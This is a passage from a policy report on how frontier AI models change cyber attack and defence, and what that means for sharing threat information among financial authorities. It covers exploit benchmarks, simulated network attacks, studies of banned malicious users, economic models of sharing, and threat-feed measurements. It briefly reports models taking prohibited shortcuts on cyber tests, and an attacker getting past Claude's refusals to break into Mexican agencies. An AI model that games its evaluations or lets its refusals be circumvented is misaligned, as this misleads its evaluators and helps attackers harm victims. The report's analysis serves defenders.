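Some of the successes may not show real attack ability. The Decoder reported that when AISI checked five models for cheating on its cyber tests, the models had tried prohibited shortcuts in 8% to 14% of runs. A real attacker could also use shortcuts, but one that exists only in a test environment wouldn't work against a target such as a bank.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

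Agencies that share vulnerability reports need to know what a model could do with a report if it leaked. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It used 898 real flaws in widely used open-source programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and in the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers gave the model the vulnerable software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The model then had two hours to produce an exploit that let it run its own commands on the target. For the main results, the researchers used models without the usual safeguards.

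Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The researchers had switched off defences that real software normally has, and they then repeated the successful cases with those defences on.

| Model | Exploits with standard defences off | Exploits with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

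Under realistic conditions, then, the best model could exploit about 5% of the flaws. That is probably an underestimate of what it could do with more effort. Each model had one attempt, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past the two-hour mark in a longer trial, and some of the flaws may be impossible for anyone to exploit. (Anthropic helped to run the Mythos tests and adjusted the model's instructions, so the gap between the top two models is not a clean comparison.)

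The speed is more worrying than the success rate. Successful runs with the defences off took Mythos Preview 55 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 50 minutes. A bank that needs 14 days to install a patch is far too slow if its software has one of these flaws. An attacker with an exploit still has to choose victims and reach their machines, but writing the exploit used to be slow and took scarce skill.

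The models also often broke in through a different flaw from the one in the description. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 break-ins and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. In most of these cases that the researchers inspected, the model had come across a more useful flaw near the first. Some of these other flaws were probably public already, since the benchmark uses old versions of software. Still, a leaked report about one flaw could plausibly lead an attacker's model to a second that nobody has reported.

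When the researchers turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The scores therefore apply to attackers who have bypassed the filters or who use a model without any.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tests models on simulated company networks it calls "cyber ranges". One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. In both ranges, the model started with access to the network, and nobody was defending the network.

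On 1 December, AISI published the results of a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Zero Energy range has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

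No security team was watching the network or responding, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have stayed hidden or kept its access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also turned the safeguards off. The lack of defenders is the biggest gap, because an attack that takes 15 hours gives a security team 15 hours to notice it. A real team might stop the attack within hours, or it might respond too late because the alert arrived on a weekend night.

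Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at tasks that tested hiding from defenders, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found that the newer model did much better on most of its other measures. This is only one comparison between two models from one developer, but if the pattern holds, models are getting better at breaking in faster than they are getting better at avoiding detection. That would favour organisations that watch their networks closely.

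Irregular also tested the models on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, without planting flaws or suggesting a route of attack. GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Neither model met any objective in the hardest group. These results are better evidence than those from AISI's ranges that a model can find unknown flaws, because the software was real and up to date. But OpenAI took part in the evaluation of its own model, and outsiders can't check the details while the flaws remain unfixed.

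Estimates of an attack's cost vary widely. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth of that with models such as Claude Opus 4.8. AISI estimates that a range run of the same size costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Even the highest figure is small for someone trying to extort a large company.

### What attackers have done with AI

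*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's apparent threat, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

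Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. 69% used it to develop tools, while only 6.5%, the group with the highest scores, used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. One account belonged to the spies behind a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out most stages by itself. The spies received the maximum score of 100, although they used no wider a range of methods than the people behind dozens of medium-risk accounts.

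The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic detected and banned, and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Anthropic did not see attackers who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own machines. These limits probably leave careful attackers under-represented. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The scores measure how worrying an account looked, and the researchers do not offer them as predictions of whether an attack would succeed. All the accounts predate the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the study shows how people misused weaker models.

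*When machines attack*, by Crisanto, Currat and Yong, gives more detail about one attack in Mexico, drawing on an investigation by Gambit Security. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. The data concerned up to 195 million people, more than Mexico's population, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died. The attacker relied on two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By Gambit's estimate, Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. An entry-level subscription costs about $20 a month.

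AI let one person sift information from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team of analysts, and tailor exploits in hours instead of days or weeks. But the attacker directed the campaign throughout and broke into several agencies by hand. Claude sometimes refused requests or asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker found ways round this. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary ones that the agencies could have fixed by patching software, changing passwords and separating networks. It is hard to know how far the same person would have got without AI.

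Gambit could describe individual refusals, so it evidently saw much of the exchange between the attacker and the models. Investigators rarely have that kind of evidence and usually have to infer from the traces of an attack whether AI played any part. Counts of "AI-enabled" attacks are therefore much weaker evidence. Crisanto and colleagues cite one from the security company CrowdStrike, which found an 89% increase in 2025. CrowdStrike also found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered to others. That average covers criminal intrusions in general, so it shows how little time defenders have, but not how much of any change in speed is due to AI.

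### New urgency, old weaknesses

On 22 June, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement warning that they expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also judged that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The three-page statement contains no figures or cases. The agencies have access to secret intelligence, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but readers can't check how much of it rests on that intelligence and how much on public tests.

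Many security specialists would answer that most victims are still breached through weak passwords and known flaws they never patched. In an earlier notice on ransomware, the NCSC, whose head signed the Five Eyes statement, attributed most incidents to "poor cyber hygiene" rather than sophisticated techniques. The Mexican case fits that description.

The two positions lead to much the same advice. The Five Eyes agencies told leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents, and conceded that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The positions differ more on what is worth sharing. If most attacks use old flaws, a faster warning about a new one protects few people, and agencies would do better to help organisations install existing patches. Early warning becomes more valuable if models make new flaws easier to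 find.

So far, records of real attacks mostly support the older view, while the tests, which used much stronger models than those attackers had, support the newer one. Frontier models probably also make known flaws more dangerous. Every flaw in ExploitGym was already known, and people with only a model subscription may now be able to exploit flaws that once required an expert.

### How long defenders keep an advantage

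Developers can limit who uses their strongest models. For example, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Such limits give defenders a lead, which lasts until open-weight models of similar ability appear, because people who download those models can remove the safeguards and run them where nobody can monitor their use.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on AISI's short tasks and got about as far as a November 2025 model on its simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it covers few networks. AISI also made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be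 slightly shorter.

A larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart tested it together before its developer released the weights, and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

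Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter, a few days after the Five Eyes statement, that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. AISI's measurements suggest that this was premature. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and the open models AISI tested had only matched models from before that jump.

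The lag is best treated as an upper limit on defenders' advantage. Attackers don't have to wait for open weights if they can get round the safeguards on a closed model, as the Mexican attacker did. Defenders also lose some of that time through their own delays. If a bank gets access to a strong model two months after its release and takes three months to fix the flaws the model finds, it finishes five months after the release, but the lead may last only four months.

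### What this changes for shared information

Indicators probably go out of date sooner. This is an inference from Guru and colleagues' finding that about two-thirds of the banned users had sought help with disguising malicious files or data. None of these studies measured how long an indicator stays useful. If a model can easily produce a different version of a tool for each victim, the digital fingerprint of one version won't help the next victim find another. Descriptions of attackers' methods should be less affected.

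Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They warn that such counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. In tests, models have turned some vulnerability reports into exploits within an hour, but the claim that this has shortened the time from report to exploit in real attacks still rests mainly on expert judgement and a few cases. If both trends continue, the bodies that pass on reports will have to rank them, because a bank that receives 20 critical warnings a day cannot treat each one as an emergency.

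Incident reports should probably also record what AI did and how much a human directed it, when the victim can tell. Defenders usually describe attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole operation, which is what set the spies in their study apart. A standard report on that campaign could list every method correctly and still omit the most important fact, that an AI agent ran the operation.

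Evaluation results have started to serve as warnings. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By then, 18 days had passed since the tests ended and about two weeks since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI and the NCSC had presumably talked in the meantime, but a foreign bank supervisor outside that conversation would have learned of the result from the news.

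A supervisor can use a warning of this kind to set a rough deadline, although this is also an inference. If open-weight models trail GPT-6.2 Astra by the same 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between about March and June 2027. A supervisor who wants banks to be patching faster by then has to tell them well in advance.

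## What economic models predict about sharing

When a bank finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it, most of the benefit goes to the software's other users, which economists call a spillover. The bank pays for the search, risks embarrassment and lawsuits, and gives up an advantage over rivals that are still exposed. The organisation that receives the report may also pass it on. In January 2003, the security company NGSS complained that CERT, the American reporting centre, had given NGSS's findings to third parties, and it eventually cut ties with CERT (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*).

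Because of this mismatch, each member is tempted to free ride on what the others share, so a group can share too little even when every member would gain from more sharing.

### Ten banks and one flaw

Suppose ten banks run the same payment software, which has a flaw none of them knows about. Each bank can expect to lose €100,000 if nobody finds the flaw before attackers do. Finding it costs €300,000, and fixing it is free. (All the figures are invented.)

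| Arrangement | What the banks do | Cost to each bank | Cost to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nobody searches | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Voluntary sharing | Still nobody searches | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Shared costs | All ten pay for one search and fix the flaw | €30,000 | €300,000 |

Permission to share changes nothing here, because a bank that searched would still spend €300,000 to save itself €100,000. The same problem arises whenever

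*b* < *C* < *nb*,

where *b* is what one bank saves, *C* is the cost of the search and *n* is the number of banks.

Splitting the cost makes every bank €70,000 better off, but a bank could gain more by dropping out of the agreement. The other nine could pay about €33,000 each and still gain, while the tenth would get the result for nothing. If several banks try this, the search may never happen. The group therefore needs a way to hold members to the agreement, such as a compulsory fee.

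Even a bank that discovers the flaw by accident may keep quiet. If reporting would cost it €20,000 in legal fees and it gains nothing from the others' safety, it saves money by staying silent, even though a warning would save the others €900,000. Legal protection like that in the United States could remove most of the €20,000 cost, but it would not pay for a search.

In their July 2026 bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues use this spillover to justify coordinated scanning and information sharing. They argue that firms may do too little to find and disclose flaws because a firm may gain less from this work than the financial system does, especially when many institutions use the same code or supplier. They also report that most bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, are cutting their payments, which lowers the private reward further.

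The argument is sound but incomplete, because the bulletin contains no estimate of the gap between private and system-wide benefits. The gap matters most for software that many small institutions use and none can afford to examine. A very large bank may find it worthwhile to scan its software on its own, and in that case coordination would mainly save others from repeating the work.

### Sharing as a substitute for spending

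The best-known model of free riding in this field comes from Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. It has two firms, each of which chooses its security spending to minimise its expected total cost:

*P*(*x*, *θy*) · *L* + *x*

Here *x* is the firm's spending, *y* is its partner's spending, and *θ* is the fraction of its security information that the partner shares. *P* is the probability of a breach, which falls as *x* or *θy* rises, and *L* is the loss from a breach.

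In the simplest version, a euro's worth of shared information replaces a euro of the firm's own spending. If the firm would spend *x*₀ without any sharing, it now spends

*x* = *x*₀ − *θy*,

or nothing if that is negative. Take two firms, A and B, that would each spend 10 alone, and let a firm that shares pass on half of its information.

| Who shares | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
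| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only B | 5 | 10 |

Both firms are equally safe in all three cases, so sharing saves each of them a third of its budget. But if A stops sharing, B has to go back to spending 10, while A still receives 5 from B and needs to spend only 5. B can reason the same way, so both stop sharing and go back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues prove more generally that when firms can choose how much to share, the stable outcome is that they share nothing.

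The model leaves out leaks, lawsuits and bad press. In the model, a firm loses by sharing only because its partner then puts less effort into its own security and has less to share in return, so legal protection would not solve the problem.

Sharing can also make a firm less safe. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. A supervisor who cares about the stability of the payment system might still consider this a worse outcome because a breach is more likely.

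Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed rebate. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. To set the rebate correctly, the body would need to know every member's probability of a breach at every level of spending, which no real sharing body knows.

The model predicts no sharing at all, but about a quarter of the organisations on Luxembourg's MISP platform had contributed to the wider community, according to *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022). Firms in the model choose only once, whereas real security teams deal with each other for years and can remember who helped. The model is therefore better at explaining why groups share too little than why they share at all.

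### When sharing brings in customers

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a different result by adding customers. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. The demand for a firm's product shifts by

*B* = *t* − *ku* + *dus* − *g*.

The firm's own security spending is *t*, and its rival's is *u*. The term *ku* covers customers who leave for a better-protected rival. The rival shares a fraction *s* of its information, and *d* measures how much this reassures the first firm's customers. The last term, *g*, is the business the firm loses when shared information leaks, and it grows with the amount the firm itself shares.

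If *d* is positive and *k* is small enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share and spend more. Sharing and spending reinforce each other, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model sharing replaces spending. Large firms share more because they have more sales to gain. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing helps them avoid a price war.

Left to themselves, the firms still share less than would be best for society. If *d* is negative, they share nothing. The free-rider problem can also return when a firm's security costs grow with its sales. Sharing then lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, which helps the rival undercut the firm that shared.

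This model suits security vendors, whose clients may notice that they cooperate. It is less convincing for banks, because few people choose a bank for its FS-ISAC membership, and it hardly applies to central banks and supervisors. Gordon and colleagues' model is probably a better guide for the members of the G7 Cyber Expert Group. However, another of Gal-Or and Ghose's results may still apply to them. When one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, both share more, so an authority that commits first might encourage others to share.

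### Making firms report

Governments can require firms to report breaches, but a firm may still hide one. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, work out how often an authority would have to check. A firm that reports a breach pays a disclosure cost *q*, which covers paperwork and damage to its reputation. A firm that hides one pays nothing more unless an audit finds the breach, in which case it pays *q* plus a fine *S*. If the probability of an audit is *a*, reporting is at least as cheap as hiding when

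*a* ≥ *q* / (*q* + *S*).

If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so this would mean 40,000 audits. A fine nine times the disclosure cost would bring the number down to 8,000.

An auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it, so heavy fines can punish firms for breaches they missed. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss a fifth of their breaches, and call this optimistic. In a second model, from *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them.

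In one economic model, compulsory breach reporting is worth its cost when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority turns reports into advice that protects others. In 2015, the modellers saw no empirical evidence that authorities were good at producing such advice. By this reasoning, the EU's new duty to report exploited flaws will be worthwhile only if national teams send out warnings that recipients can use.

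### How long to wait before publishing a flaw

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides when to publish a software flaw and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A publication deadline pushes it to patch sooner. The best policy is usually to publish after a delay, because immediate publication would leave users exposed without a fix and permanent secrecy would remove the pressure to patch.

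A much cruder version than theirs shows how large the delay can be. Suppose that producing a patch in *T* days costs the maker *K*/*T*, because haste is expensive, and that customers lose *h* for each day they wait. The total cost, *K*/*T* + *hT*, is lowest when

*T* = √(*K*/*h*).

If that comes to 30 days, a maker that bears only a quarter of its customers' losses will take 60 days. A public body could correct this by announcing that it will publish after 30 days.

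Some evidence suggests that software makers respond to such pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which draws on records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus, found that disclosure speeds up patch releases. But a patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it, and a deadline for the maker does not make the bank install it any faster.

### When finding flaws is cheap

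These models date from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took scarce skill. Suppose a frontier model cuts the cost of the search in the ten-bank example from €300,000 to €30,000. Any one bank would then gain by searching alone. Each might still wait for another to go first, or all ten might pay for the same search, but the flaw is much less likely to go undetected. For software that a model can examine cheaply, coordinated scanning mostly prevents duplicated work and helps banks that have no access to a strong model.

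Now suppose the search turns up 50 flaws and each bank can fix only ten before attackers strike. A warning about a 51st flaw is useless unless that flaw is more dangerous than one of the ten the bank would otherwise fix. The banks would gain from sharing news of which flaws attackers are using and the results of their patch tests. Without those results, each bank would have to check for itself that a patch doesn't break the payment system. Patch testing now has the spillover that finding flaws had before, and each bank is again tempted to leave the work to others.

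Several models examine this shift. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue with limited capacity, where overloaded staff also get worse at judging which flaws are urgent. If a team receives 20 flaws a day and can fix 15, the backlog reaches 150 after a month, and faster discovery only lengthens it. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting a flaw can keep growing until it is patched, so each day of delay may do more harm than the last.

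*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) is more hopeful about discovery. In its model, a defender and an attacker race to find the same flaw, and the attacker gives up searching once

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

For the defender, *m* is the rate of discovery and *μ* is the rate of repair. For the attacker, *v* is the value of access, *r* is how productive the search is, and *c* is the cost of each unit of search effort. Below the threshold, the attacker wins the race with probability 1 − √*R*, where *R* is the left-hand side divided by the right. If *R* is ¼, the attacker wins 50% of the time. If AI then cuts *c* to a quarter of its previous value, *R* falls to 1/16 and the attacker wins 75% of the time. If the defender's discovery rate then quadruples, the attacker's chance returns to 50%.

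Equal progress on both sides therefore cancels out in this model. But Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheaper tools can favour attackers even when both sides adopt them at the same pace, because a defender has to protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in. The two results are compatible, since the model describes a race for a single flaw and their argument concerns all of an organisation's flaws together.

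The race model differs more fundamentally from the queueing model. In the race model, a flaw that the defender finds first does no harm, so faster discovery can make up for slow repairs, whereas in the queueing model a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. The queueing model seems closer to a bank that takes two weeks to install a patch, while the race model may better describe a browser maker. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before Mythos Preview's public release, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026).

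In the formula for the best publication date, *h* rises when attackers can rediscover a flaw cheaply, which shortens the wait. But rushing costs a maker more when it has hundreds of other flaws to fix, so *K* rises and the wait should be longer. If *h* and *K* both quadruple, the best date stays the same. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives some support to earlier publication. In its model, releasing an update reveals the flaw to the attacker, and releasing it can be the best policy only when the attacker could have searched for an unknown flaw cheaply anyway.

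*The Oracle's Gambit* focuses on AI developers' decision about who gets a stronger model first. Once keeping flaws secret offers little protection, that decision matters more than when any one flaw is published.

AI's effect on compulsory reporting is unclear. Better detection would mean fewer fines for firms that simply missed a breach, but an authority that receives far more reports may give worse advice on each.

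### States that spy on each other

Gordon and colleagues assume that no firm gains when another suffers a breach. They acknowledge that a firm that did gain would have a reason to withhold information, but they exclude this case to study subtler obstacles. The case is hard to exclude when states share information, because intelligence services use software flaws to break into foreign systems.

Suppose ten states replace the ten banks, and one of them finds the flaw. It can quietly protect its own systems, and it values the flaw at €500,000 for spying. A warning would save the other nine €900,000 in total, so in principle they could pay the finder for the warning and everyone would gain. But the finder would first have to reveal that it had information to sell, and the others would start looking for the flaw themselves.

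Spies may also read the warnings. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that, in some contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, information helps a defender who receives it alone but cannot help if the attacker receives it too. In other contests, partial disclosure helps the defender without helping the attacker, while full disclosure does not. The proofs concern an AI system that advises both sides, but the same reasoning applies to a channel that spies have penetrated. This reasoning favours warnings that tell a bank which service to take offline without explaining how the flaw works.

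Compulsory reporting fails with a foreign intelligence agency because no authority can audit it or fine it for staying silent. With a fine of zero, Laube and Böhme's formula requires an audit every time, and even then the agency would be equally well off reporting or staying silent.

Better defence in one place can also harm others. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) describes a model by Bono in which one organisation's investment in AI defence redirects the attacker to another. A country whose banks are well protected might then gain little from helping its neighbours, unless its banks depend on theirs. The model in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) resembles relations between states more closely than the older models do, because every player both attacks and defends.

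These problems are probably milder within the G7 Cyber Expert Group than between governments in general. Its members' financial systems depend on each other, and finance ministries and bank supervisors don't usually run hacking operations. Aldasoro and colleagues call cross-border sharing indispensable, but accept that geopolitics can limit it in areas such as threat intelligence. The group may find it easier to exchange workarounds and patch test results than details of unpatched flaws, which are much more useful to a spy.

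## What measurements of shared threat data show

The economic models assume that shared information is valuable. Researchers have checked this by collecting what companies and sharing groups pass on and comparing the collections with each other and with outside records. The shared data is mostly indicators, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, and much of it comes from "feeds", lists of indicators that a provider keeps updating. Nearly all of the data predates frontier AI.

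### Four measures and ten invented servers

Suppose ten servers, numbered 1 to 10, are attacking banks this week. Feed A lists servers 1 to 4, plus a harmless hospital server. Feed B lists servers 4, 5 and 6. Server 4 began attacking on Monday. Feed B listed it on Tuesday and Feed A on Friday.

| Measure | What it means | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Share of the feed's entries that the other feed also has | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
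| Accuracy | Share of the feed's entries that belong there | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Coverage | Share of the real threats that the feed lists | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Timeliness | Delay between the start of an attack and its listing (server 4) | 4 days | 1 day |

Anyone with both feeds can work out the overlap and see that B listed server 4 three days before A. Coverage and accuracy are much harder to measure because nobody has the full list of ten. Researchers have to use an imperfect substitute, often VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with scanners from dozens of security companies.

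### Most indicators turn up in only one place

In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues applied measures like these to 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints. They collected the data between December 2017 and July 2018 from free public lists, two paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange. They sorted the address feeds by type of threat and compared feeds within each type. Of the addresses scanning the internet for weak machines, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses guessing passwords, and over 97% for the other four types, which included spam and malware servers. Data from most of the same feeds in 2016 showed a similar pattern.

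Expensive threat feeds also have little in common. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial services, to which the researchers had rare access because one of them was an intern at a customer. Vendors of this class charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The researchers compared the indicators that each vendor published from 2013 to 2018 for 22 hacking groups both claimed to track. On average, the vendors had 2.8% of the internet addresses in common, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints. The highest overlap was 21%, for one group's internet addresses. Less than 1% of either vendor's recent indicators appeared in any of four large free feeds, although the researchers had designed that comparison to find as much overlap as possible.

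The customer cooperated on condition that the researchers not name it or the vendors, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The researchers also saw only the topic packages this customer had bought.

According to Li and colleagues, *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas et al., 2016) combined the abusive traffic received by six Google services and found little overlap between them. The services probably attract different abusers, or the same abusers using different machines. Rivalry between companies can't explain the low overlap, since Google runs all six.

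### What low overlap means

Low overlap suggests that each vendor misses most of a hacking group's activity, because two vendors that were both tracking the group thoroughly would list many of the same servers. It also means that a second feed adds more to the first. A bank that has both A and B knows about six of the ten servers, instead of the three or four it would know about from one feed.

The overlap alone doesn't show what share of all attacking servers the feeds cover. Feeds A and B list six attacking servers between them and have one in common. With that same overlap, the two feeds together would cover every attacking server if only those six existed, but only 0.6% if there were a thousand.

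Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish and count how many of them turn up in a second catch. If A and B each found servers at random, the share of A's attacking servers that B also lists would be an estimate of B's coverage. That share is 1 in 4, close to the true figure of 30%. If the paid vendors were equally thorough and found domain names at random, an overlap of 4% would mean that each had found only about 8% of a group's domains.

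But vendors don't find indicators at random, because they learn about many attacks from their own customers' networks. If one vendor's customers are mostly in the United States and the other's are mostly in Japan, each could catch every attack on its own customers and the two could still have almost no indicators in common. The 8% figure therefore follows only from the pessimistic reading.

An independent count of the threats would help distinguish the two readings. Li and colleagues had one for scanning, from a "network telescope" at the University of California, San Diego, which monitors a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them in quick succession is almost certainly scanning. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the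 scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them. The feeds listed only around 10% of the larger scanners, which contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

The pessimistic reading is mostly right for scanning, but its implications for other threats are less clear. Scanning is indiscriminate and extremely common, and a provider may reasonably leave out small scanners that threaten nobody in particular. There is no equivalent of a network telescope for observing targeted attacks, such as a spy's attacks on three finance ministries.

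For targeted attacks, the best substitute is a fully reconstructed case, in which investigators know every server the attacker used. They can then check which vendors had listed those servers, and when. One bank in Bouwman and colleagues' interviews did something similar after an advanced attacker targeted it. It asked four vendors what they knew about the attacker and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor had nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. After a few more such tests, the bank chose to work with those two.

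A third possibility is that the sources complement each other but the recipients gain little. If the abusers who attack one Google service never attack another, a list from the first won't protect the second. To test for this, a recipient can search its own logs for indicators others have shared and count how many appear, especially after the warning. The G7 authorities could run the same test across borders. Reports from French and Japanese banks may well overlap little, and sharing them would help only if attackers reuse their servers or methods in both countries.

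### Delays and mistakes

The feeds' delays range from hours to months. Most of the scanning feeds that Li and colleagues could compare with the telescope had a median delay of one to three days, and one had a median of almost nine. Larger feeds were not reliably faster than smaller ones. When both paid vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average. There were only 44 such cases in six years, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the vendors' data. A security manager at an oil and gas company told the interviewers that his industry's own network often had information before the paid providers did.

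For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected STIX entries from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in these sources no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal. Malicious files took much longer. A fingerprint of the first known sample of WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, reached one source 96 days after the file was first uploaded to VirusTotal and another after 109 days. People often upload files before anyone knows what they are, so part of that delay may have been the time it took to recognise the threat rather than to share it.

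Jin and colleagues also found that repetition can inflate a feed's volume. Of the 10.4 million entries they collected, 38% duplicated another entry from the same source, while only about 4% duplicated one from a different source. Together, the ten sources published an average of 2,063 unique entries a day. Jin and colleagues contrast this with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that a German testing institute registers daily. The comparison makes the sources look worse than they are, because many new programs are slight variations on old ones, and one good description of an attack method can help defenders catch thousands of them.

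The larger problem is that few entries contained such descriptions. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that a security system could use to detect an attack, and more than half presented their information as prose. Among entries that named an attacker, 19% contained incorrect information. These gaps and errors limit the benefit of a common format. Jin and colleagues excluded 19 of the 84 STIX-related services they considered because these were closed or charged a fee, so trusted groups may do better than these figures suggest.

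Li and colleagues also checked the 47 address feeds for obvious errors. Twenty-one contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that automatically blocked everything in such a feed could cut off its staff from tools they use every day. This check catches only obvious errors, so the true error rates must be higher.

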